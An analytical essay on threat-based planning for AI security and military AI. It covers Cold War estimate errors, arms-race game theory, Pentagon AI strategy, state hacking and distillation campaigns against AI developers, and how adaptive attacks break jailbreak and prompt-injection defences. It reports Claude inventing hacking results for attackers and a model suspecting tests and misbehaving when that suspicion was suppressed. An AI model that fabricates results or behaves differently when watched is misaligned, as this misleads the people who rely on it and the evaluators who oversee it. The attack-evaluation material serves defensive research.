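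The most serious limit is that some losses are irreversible. The Board estimated that an attack on the country's basic services might be no worse than a power cut of a few days if engineers could reverse its effects. If it physically wrecked generators and pumps, rebuilding could take months or years. Nobody can call back a missile that a hijacked system has launched, and the owner of a stolen model can't undo the theft. Designers can sometimes gain time by adding a delay, as a bank does when it holds a large transfer for a day. But a day's delay is useless in air defence, and it doesn't help once a thief has a copy of the model weights.

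For the firm choosing between a light and a hardened design, adding 3 to the price of the light design was worthwhile because it cut the cost of a breach from 40 to 10. Against a state, the resilient design beats the hardened one only if it brings that cost below 17.5. If the firm's main asset is a secret that a thief can copy, the extra 3 may not reduce the cost at all. The firm would then lose an average of 36 against the state, compared with 18 for the hardened design, so it would have done better to spend its money on keeping the thief out.

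## The case that worst-case planning does harm

Some critics think planning for the strongest opponent can do harm as well as cost money. Governments that planned this way have bought forces they did not need, and their preparations may have frightened rivals into arming. Officials can also cite a strong rival as a reason to skip safeguards, and critics of American military AI say this is now happening.

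### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy bombers over Moscow. According to the usual account, ten of them passed the foreign visitors, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28. The next year an American U-2 spy plane photographed a single base full of bombers. Analysts assumed that other bases held as many, but that base held the whole fleet. They had little other information. The military history site Weapons and Warfare recounts that a commission formed in 1953 had found that the best information on Soviet bases came from German maps of the Second World War, which stopped at the Urals.

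The prediction that the Soviet Union would have almost 800 heavy bombers by 1960 dates from this period. By mid-1961, American analysts estimated that it had about 150. The US Air Force had meanwhile built up its own fleet, which peaked at more than 2,500 bombers.

The United States then made a similar mistake about long-range missiles. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* since published by the State Department, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The head of Air Force intelligence favoured the upper end. The CIA (1961) acknowledged that June that analysts relied much more on indirect evidence for missiles than for bombers. This evidence included their ideas about how Soviet planners thought.

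In another *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to severely damage American bomber bases in a first salvo. That number is useful to a defender, but it is a poor guide to what the other side will build. The same analysts believed that Soviet leaders saw the missiles mainly as a deterrent.

By September 1961, US intelligence analysts had much better evidence, partly from satellites. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) described its new figures as better supported than any earlier ones, and put the number of Soviet missile launchers at 10 to 25. Historians have since estimated that about four were ready for use.

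John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. Carl Kaysen, one of his advisers, asked whether the planned American force was based on an exaggerated estimate, and whether it might provoke a Soviet build-up. The estimate of Soviet strength had fallen by about nine tenths, but according to Weapons and Warfare, Kaysen's case for a smaller force had limited effect, and in November officials settled on 1,200 long-range missiles.

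The Soviet Union had encouraged both mistakes. A weak state that fears attack has good reason to look strong, and it can easily bluff a planner who always assumes a strong opponent.

### When the opponent was stronger than expected

Competitive realists can point to states that underestimated an opponent. In early October 1973, Israeli intelligence officers watched Egypt and Syria mass their troops but thought war unlikely. They had good information that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields. But President Sadat had decided not to wait, and on 6 October the two countries attacked. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Israel had gone on alert that spring, at considerable expense, but no attack came then, which made its leaders more reluctant to go on alert again.

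On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli officers had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier and judged it beyond the group's abilities.

Israel had studied both opponents closely, as people who favor designing for the likely opponent recommend, but its analysts kept an old judgement after the opponent had changed. We can't tell from these four cases which kind of mistake is more common, since people remember the ones that ended in scandal or disaster. But the harm differed greatly. The United States wasted money over several years and could have stopped at any point, while Israel lost thousands of people before it could correct its error.

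Some of the American money also bought protection against a threat that did arrive, but later than expected. A later estimate in the State Department's records put Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, about three years after analysts had feared a force of that size. American spending may have hastened the Soviet buildup. Some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind and the Americans had announced that they knew it.

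### How defence can look like preparation for attack

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma* in 1950. A state that arms only to protect itself cannot prove its motives, so its neighbour arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Planning for the worst case makes this worse. A force that can defeat a rival's strongest possible attack may also be strong enough to attack the rival, and a rival that also plans for the worst case will assume that the force is meant for attack.

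In 1978 another political scientist, Robert Jervis, explained why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. Its severity depends first on whether defence has the advantage over attack. Suppose two states have 100,000 soldiers each. If an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender, both states are safe, and either could double its army without endangering the other. If an attacker needs only nine soldiers for every ten defenders, neither state is safe. The first needs more than 111,000 soldiers to protect itself, the second then needs more than 123,000, and the build-up continues because no pair of army sizes makes both safe.

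The second variable is whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A concrete shelter protects a bomber and cannot attack anyone, but a missile accurate enough to hit the other side's missiles in their silos could be meant for retaliation or a first strike.

| | Others can tell defence from offence | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Safest: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone | A mild dilemma: both sides can be safe with similar forces |
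| Attack has the advantage | Defence is expensive, but aggressors give themselves away by what they buy | Most dangerous: every state has to arm, and none can show why |

The usual reply, which Jervis accepted, is that some rivals do intend to attack and that restraint encourages them, as Britain and France found with Hitler. A build-up can also have causes unrelated to the other side, such as the rivalry within the Soviet arms industry in McNamara's time. A planner who invokes the security dilemma therefore needs evidence that the rival is reacting to him.

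### Hardening an AI system and fielding an AI weapon

Most hardening of AI systems belongs in the safest part of Jervis's table. A company that locks up its model weights, or tests whether strangers can manipulate its chatbot, threatens nobody. But hardening a weapon can threaten others, because a drone that can fly through jamming is better at both attacking and defending.

Protection can also alarm a rival who relies on being able to do damage. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review, describes a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under this proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any project that sought sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), to deter one another from pursuing it. A country that made its data centres impossible to sabotage would escape the threat, much as one with perfect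 missile defences would escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals might therefore feel they had to act before the protection was finished.

AI weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. The same drone can guard a coast or attack one, depending on software that satellites cannot photograph and that its owner can change overnight. It is also unclear whether AI favours attack, since cheap drones can both overwhelm a defender and stop an invading column of tanks. If commanders come to believe that whoever acts first will win, they will have a reason to act early.

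In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond by letting machines make more of the decisions. If so, each side would find it harder to interpret the other's actions and to supervise its own weapons.

### The race to superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the view that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. They accept the view's assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make a race self-defeating.

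A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require the ability to stop it from retaliating. A rival who saw this coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first. A state could avoid that risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, it kept the project secret, or its rivals believed they could still win. The winner would also own a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, which would be a mortal danger if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

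Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back than race if the other also holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Some invented payoffs for one state show the difference.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to the state on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state should race at any value of *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

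Minimax gives a different answer from expected loss here too. The worst result of holding back is 0 and the worst result of racing is 2, so a government that plans for the worst case will race even if it is 99% sure that its rival won't. If both governments plan this way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back, which makes this the clearest case of worst-case planning producing the outcome it was supposed to prevent.

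The argument assumes that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. A government would disagree if it expected to keep control of the system and doubted that anyone would dare to attack its data centres. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can show only that people who expect a decisive advantage should worry about losing control.

They also think inspectors could verify an agreement, which would raise *p*, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This looks doubtful if the project grows out of commercial models. The US military already uses commercial models in war, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces used Anthropic's Claude model through a targeting platform to generate and rank roughly 1,000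 targets in the first 24 hours.

Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that there is much of a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), as MINT Research summarise it, he argues that the story of a US–China race to human-level AI comes largely from Western writers and could bring that race about by excusing carelessness about safety and speeding up military use. He notes that Chinese public statements emphasise economic modernisation and, on military AI, rules to prevent an arms race.

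Public statements are weak evidence of what an army is doing. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found China testing AI for combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about racing to build superintelligence, which is different from buying AI to track ships. A planner can reasonably accept that China is a capable military opponent and still doubt that it is in that race.

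### Deploy faster or harden first

In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* is how closely an AI system pursues the goals its operators intend. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and he named testing and certification among the possible obstacles.

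The department has kept to this position. The Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, The Decoder reports. In November the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but left the existing programmes unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

There is a serious case for speed. Soldiers learn what a system is good for by using it, and if the army replaces its models every month, an enemy who has studied an old one has to start again. Delay can lead to deaths and waste money. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, who runs the department's AI office, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Kane and Chaudhry, who worry about the strategy's effects, agree that the department should have removed many of the old barriers long ago.

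A strong opponent gives an army reason both to hurry and to be careful. Suppose a new model provides 10 units of value for each month of use, and testing delays it by two months, for a loss of 20. The model has a 20% chance of having a serious fault that would do 400 units of damage if it caused harm, and testing catches half of such faults. If nobody is looking for the fault, it has perhaps a one in four chance of causing harm, so testing prevents 10 units of damage on average and the army should skip it. If an enemy is sure to find and exploit the fault, testing prevents 40 units on average and the army should test. But if the same enemy would also exploit the delay, raising the loss to 30 units a month, the total loss is 60 and the army should skip testing. These numbers are invented, but they show that assuming a strong opponent does not by itself settle whether to test first.

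Hegseth's public text deals mainly with a rival who adopts AI quickly. It does not discuss a rival who jams or steals American systems or poisons their data, though its classified annexes may. Wohlstetter complained of planners whose imagined enemy attacked only in convenient ways, and a rival who adopts AI quickly but never interferes with American systems would be equally convenient. The Navy, however, does ask for shipboard language models that keep working when an enemy jams communications.

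In the CNAS essay, Scharre supports moving faster but denies that rules or ethical worries hold the department back. He blames slow bureaucracy and purchasing, and military cultures that resist change. He also gives an example of how weak safeguards can slow an army down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because the operators did not understand what the automated system was doing. After the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion.

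Hidden faults make the trade-off harder to judge. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in a series of obstacle courses. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so training could not reveal whether the agent had learned to find the coin or only to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. War is full of unfamiliar situations, and an enemy will try to create more of them.

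More capable models may also notice when they are being tested. On some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. CNAS concede that such tests are often contrived and that models have so far behaved worse in experiments than in actual use. The evidence of suspicion also weakens the case for a quick round of testing, because a month of tests might miss a fault. It better supports limiting what a new model can access until it has a record of use.

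Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that the whole argument sets aside agreed limits on risk. They recall that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed risk analysis for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that a reactor should expose no one to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and leave others to decide how much to accept.

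Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups now use an arms race with China to justify lower standards, and that they make this decision themselves. They think this weakens the United States, because an enemy can exploit unreliable systems once they are part of US defences. The historical comparison is a good answer to the claim that a race leaves no time for safety engineering. But Starr's limits were for power stations in peacetime. A commander who holds back a targeting system may lose soldiers as a result, and a limit on the risk from the system alone doesn't include those losses.

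### Telling justified speed from corner-cutting

Both sides could settle some of this dispute with records the department already keeps or could start keeping. The most useful records would show how long each stage of getting a system to soldiers takes. If the whole process takes two years and testing takes three weeks, cutting the tests saves almost no time, and Scharre is right about the causes of delay. If testing takes a year and seldom finds anything, the Barrier Removal Board has a good case for waiving it.

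The board could also record each waiver and compare the later results of systems that skipped a test with those of systems that did not. A fair comparison would have to account for the board waiving tests mostly for low-risk systems. Officials could state in advance what failure would make them withdraw a system, since otherwise they can describe any failure as a lesson learned. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology and not by reliability. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of each system's effect on its mission, though he did not ask for a count of errors.

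Anyone who cites a rival as the reason for haste should be able to say what the rival could do during a delay, and should change the plan if the estimate of the rival changes. Kennedy's officials kept a large missile programme after the missile gap disappeared, which suggests that the gap was never their only reason for it.

Spending is another sign of whether an organisation means to go fast safely, since one that does would hire more testers as it deploys more systems. Kane and Chaudhry point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made the reliability of military AI one of its four pillars but named no office to ensure it and directed no money to the work. Dropping requirements had not made the department fast either, since it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

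The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance, not rules. But none of these gaps would be hard to fill, and leaving seven posts empty seems unlikely to help the United States stay ahead of China.

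The evidence of actual harm is thinner. Earlier in 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, written with AI's help, wrongly described its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which relied on four unnamed sources. A human analyst shared in the mistake, and the boarding did not go ahead. If it had, Chinese leaders would have had to decide whether the Americans had made an error or had meant to seize the ship, and a government that plans for the worst case would have assumed they meant to seize it.

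## How capable the attackers of AI systems have been

Which opponent to plan for should depend partly on who has attacked AI systems so far. Competitive realists expect the attackers to include states and rich companies that deliberately target AI developers and change their methods when a defence stops them. People who would design for the likely opponent expect mostly opportunists using old methods, which is what Apruzzese and colleagues found before 2022. Advocates of resilience expect attackers to come back after a company blocks them, and sometimes to succeed. Critics who think worst-case planning does harm expect companies and governments to exaggerate how capable their opponents are, especially when this helps them win a political argument.

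In many published cases, attackers used AI against other targets. Hackers who use a chatbot to break into a bank, for example, have to get past the chatbot's safeguards, but their target is the bank. Such cases provide little evidence about who wants to steal or sabotage a model. They still matter here because hackers who can break into a bank this way can try the same on an AI company.

### A spying campaign that AI mostly carried out

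In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that someone was using its Claude model to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It banned the group's accounts over the ten days after it noticed the activity, and warned the affected organisations.

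Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the time was at most about 14% in both.

These figures measure how much work the AI did, not how well it worked. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The operators also relied overwhelmingly on free testing software and wrote little code of their own beyond what connected the tools. If Anthropic is right about who they were, a state's hackers used ordinary tools because those were good enough. This fits the view that attackers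 limit their effort, though these attackers were capable.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records, and did not explain why it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. It estimated the AI's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests to Claude, which leaves out anything people did elsewhere, so the human share may have been larger. The report also ends by recommending Anthropic's own product to defenders. But a company gains little by announcing that its product helped spies break into government agencies. The campaign probably happened much as described, but the attribution remains an allegation by one company.

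Anthropic gave outsiders more evidence to check in a later case. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and lists technical traces of the group's activity. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers who work for the Russian state. Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods in July. States therefore do use commercial AI models for spying, whether or not the account of GTG-1002 is accurate.

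### Rivals who copy models

Companies that compete with the AI developers have attacked their models more directly, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude, which it does not offer in China. In February 2026, OpenAI complained to a House committee about DeepSeek and other Chinese firms, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers.

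| Developer | Exchanges, Anthropic, February 2026 | Exchanges, Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |

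The periods differ, and part of the increase may come from better detection. Even so, Alibaba's total averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day for three months. At an assumed five cents each, the exchanges would cost about $7.5 million in total. A large company can easily afford that, but a lone hacker would have to charge it to someone else.

The accused firms also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Alibaba lost one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and switched to a second. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, the strongest model Anthropic offers to the public, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protection. If Anthropic's account is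 correct, these firms behaved as competitive realists predict.

Well-resourced opponents can still be careless. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic, an American company, received working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user it thinks was linked to the Chinese army.

The US government has made the same accusation more broadly. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning about six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believe the firms have extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew.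 The firms copied models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Caixin Global (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core" of the firms' development strategy.

The accused firms have said little. Liu (2026) reported for CNN in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusations by late February. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to work for SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

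In a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models and said distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry rejected the September warning as unfounded and threatened to retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

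American developers face similar complaints about their own training data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic says the copying was fair use. The lawsuits are relevant to whether distillation is wrong, but not to how capable those who do it are.

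Some parts of the accusation are better supported than others. Someone has almost certainly been copying American models on a large scale, since several companies noticed it separately. Google found extraction attempts against Gemini, and Microsoft's researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, according to Just Security.

The claims about which firms did the copying are detailed but remain allegations. Anthropic says it traced the accounts, in some cases to individual researchers, through network addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to requests. It has not published those records for others to check. The agencies' claim that the Chinese government knew is an inference, which they acknowledge by using the word "likely".

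Anthropic has long supported American limits on chip exports to China, and it defends them with the claim that the Chinese models owe much of their quality to distillation. People who suspect companies of exaggerating their opponents' abilities can reasonably ask for proof, such as a comparison of similar models trained with and without the copied answers.

### Thieves, insiders and people after access keys

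The campaigns in the table collected the models' answers, not their weights. In at least one case, prosecutors have alleged the theft of other AI secrets. The US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing them and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An employee needs much less skill than an outsider to steal from his own company, so this case is poor evidence of how skilled foreign hackers are, but it is a reason to guard against insiders as well.

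The clearest attack on AI companies in Anthropic's September report came from a Russian-speaking criminal hacker or group known for extorting money from hotel booking and financial companies. The attacker broke into a test system at an AI vendor and took its access keys, which let a program use a model and charge the use to the key's owner. The attacker then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but more than a dozen attempts to do so all failed. Anthropic says the attacker never got into its own systems.

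Most criminals who attack AI systems collect access keys that customers have left exposed in websites, apps and published code, then sell them or use them to run their own attacks at the owner's expense. One group of thieves used a victim's key for about three weeks. People who favor designing for the likely opponent have these opportunists in mind, and a shop that adds a chatbot to its website should worry about them first. But a leading AI developer's likely opponent is a rich and adaptable rival.

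In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described distillation alongside older kinds of espionage and methods that the Chinese Communist Party might use in future. He argued that, in their most extreme form, these methods would involve substantial support from China's security services. Developers can reasonably prepare for this, but it is a prediction and doesn't show that the security services run the current campaigns.

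### Does AI make a state's abilities cheap?

Large operations used to need many skilled people, whom few attackers other than states could afford to hire. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report, Withers (2025) takes this as a sign of how much labour they need, since a sophisticated attack requires months of planning and thousands of hours of work. AI agents can now supply some of that labour, so a large operation no longer needs a large staff. In July 2026, roughly 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

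Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and then sold it. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI systems to work together, rather than for their technical skill.

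The September 2026 report describes a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who targeted 42 political organisations, media companies and their suppliers, and breached at least 14 of them. In another case from the report, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. The group also used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws, and one of these automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

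The Defense Science Board's six tiers give a rough measure of the change. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, so he, like the students, would qualify for tier III, and AI agents did some of the work that tier IV's large teams once hired staff to do. But neither the activist nor the students did anything that would put them in the top two tiers, which involve operations such as recruiting a spy in a chip factory, and a state still needs people for that.

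Anthropic's conclusion that intent, and no longer sophistication, is the main difference between criminals and state groups goes too far. Anthropic sees only the part of an operation that runs through Claude, where a criminal and a state can use the same tool. It can't see a state's other resources, such as informants, stolen equipment or large teams of analysts who can read what the hackers took. The undergraduates were studying computing, and one had worked at a security company, so they are weak evidence of what an unskilled person could do. Anthropic itself says that people still choose the targets and review the results, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

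An attacker who rents a commercial model also depends on a company that can watch him and close his accounts. Models with openly published weights remove this obstacle, so it matters how far they lag behind the best commercial models at hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic cited tests in which AI's hacking abilities had doubled in six months. At that pace, an open model a year behind the best commercial one would have a quarter of its hacking ability, and open models would match today's best in a year. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may shorten the lag. Anthropic says that Zhipu copied another American model's answers to hacking problems before releasing GLM 5.3, an open model.

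Defenders can use AI too, and Withers thinks that until recently it helped them more than it helped attackers. He gives three reasons why this may change. The first is cost. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, and a thorough search of one system by the best model costs $10,000. With these invented figures, the company would pay $10 million to check everything, while an attacker could search ten systems for $100,000. The attacker's advantage depends on the price and on how different the systems are. If a search costs $10, the company can check them all for $10,000. If all 1,000 run the same program, one search may find the flaws in every copy, and the maker can fix them before release.

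His second reason is speed. An AI that could carry out a whole attack by itself would let an army time its cyberattacks to fit an invasion and leave people less chance to calm a crisis. The third is that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders. When Claude gave GTG-1002 made-up passwords, the group lost some time. But if a hospital's AI shut down patient records because it falsely detected an attack on them, people could die.

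Withers wrote in September 2025 that there were only early signs that AI systems could carry out complex operations alone. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 that same month, so he seems to have been too cautious about how soon attackers would benefit. He may still be right that neither attackers nor defenders are bound to gain the advantage, since that depends on the tools and on who gets them first. The cases show that AI has let some attackers work faster and at lower cost, but not whether it has helped attackers more than defenders, because nobody publishes a comparable list of break-ins that AI prevented.

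### Attackers nobody noticed

The best attackers are the least likely to appear in these reports. Suppose a company has recorded 45 operations by ordinary hackers and one by an elite team. If it notices half of all ordinary operations, there were about 90 of them. Estimating the number of elite operations requires knowing how often the company notices those too.

| Share of elite operations noticed | Elite operations in reality | Elite share of all operations |
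|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 53% |

The same records therefore can't show whether elite teams are very rare or the majority of attackers. GTG-1002 sent Claude several requests a second at its peak, and the sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic might never have noticed a group that worked more slowly or ran a model on its own computers. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, but that could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the hackers hid better.

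The choice of which cases to publish creates a bias in the opposite direction. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so a reader who counts them will overestimate the average attacker's skill. This does not simply cancel out the first bias, which concerns the attackers Anthropic missed rather than those it caught.

Better records could reduce both. Companies could grade a random sample of all the attacks they detect, including failed ones, and publish the results. Victims could confirm or deny what Anthropic says about them, even if only to a government agency that then reports the totals. Governments could also require AI developers to disclose any theft of model weights, much as many already require firms to report the loss of customers' data.

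Two separate lists of attacks would allow an estimate of how many attacks are on neither. Suppose a company knows of 40 operations, an intelligence agency knows of 30, and 6 are on both lists. The company has noticed 6 of the agency's 30, which suggests that it notices about one operation in five, so the true total would be about 200. This assumes that the two find operations independently. A team that hides well from one probably hides well from the other, so the real number would be higher.

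A more direct method is for a company to hire teams of different skill to attack it, without telling the staff who watch for intruders, and count how many attempts the staff notice. Suppose they catch 18 of 20 attempts by ordinary hackers and 2 of 20 by former intelligence officers. The company would then multiply the number of elite operations in its records by about ten to estimate the true number. With only 20 attempts, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so each recorded operation might represent anywhere from three to eighty real ones.

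## Whether AI defences hold against opponents who adapt

Several of the attackers Anthropic described changed their methods when a safeguard stopped them. A company buying a defence therefore needs to know how well it works against someone who has already encountered it. Most published tests don't measure this, because they use a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. The developer reports that the defence stops nearly all of them, but an opponent can then read the paper or try the product and build an attack for that defence.

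Whether attackers choose their attacks before or after seeing the defence makes a large difference. A filter that blocks 990 of 1,000 known attacks scores 99%, but an attacker who can study it will use one of the ten that work, or change one of the others until it works. An adaptive test lets the attacker do this, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle of assuming that the enemy knows the system.

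Researchers first ran into the problem with image classifiers, which attackers can mislead with small changes to a picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, so standard attacks failed even though misleading pictures still existed. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

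Developers then began to run adaptive tests on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows that thirteen defences whose developers had tried this could still be broken. No single method would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such tests cannot be automated. People who have just built a defence may also be poor judges of it, since they have a strong incentive to stop looking for weaknesses once their own attacks fail.

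### The Attacker Moves Second

Researchers developed new defences for chatbots and AI agents, but went back to evaluating them with fixed tests. The defences address two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

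Three of the defences change the wording of the model's instructions, for instance by marking which text to trust. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate model to filter out suspicious text. The last two rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the untrusted text probably caused them.

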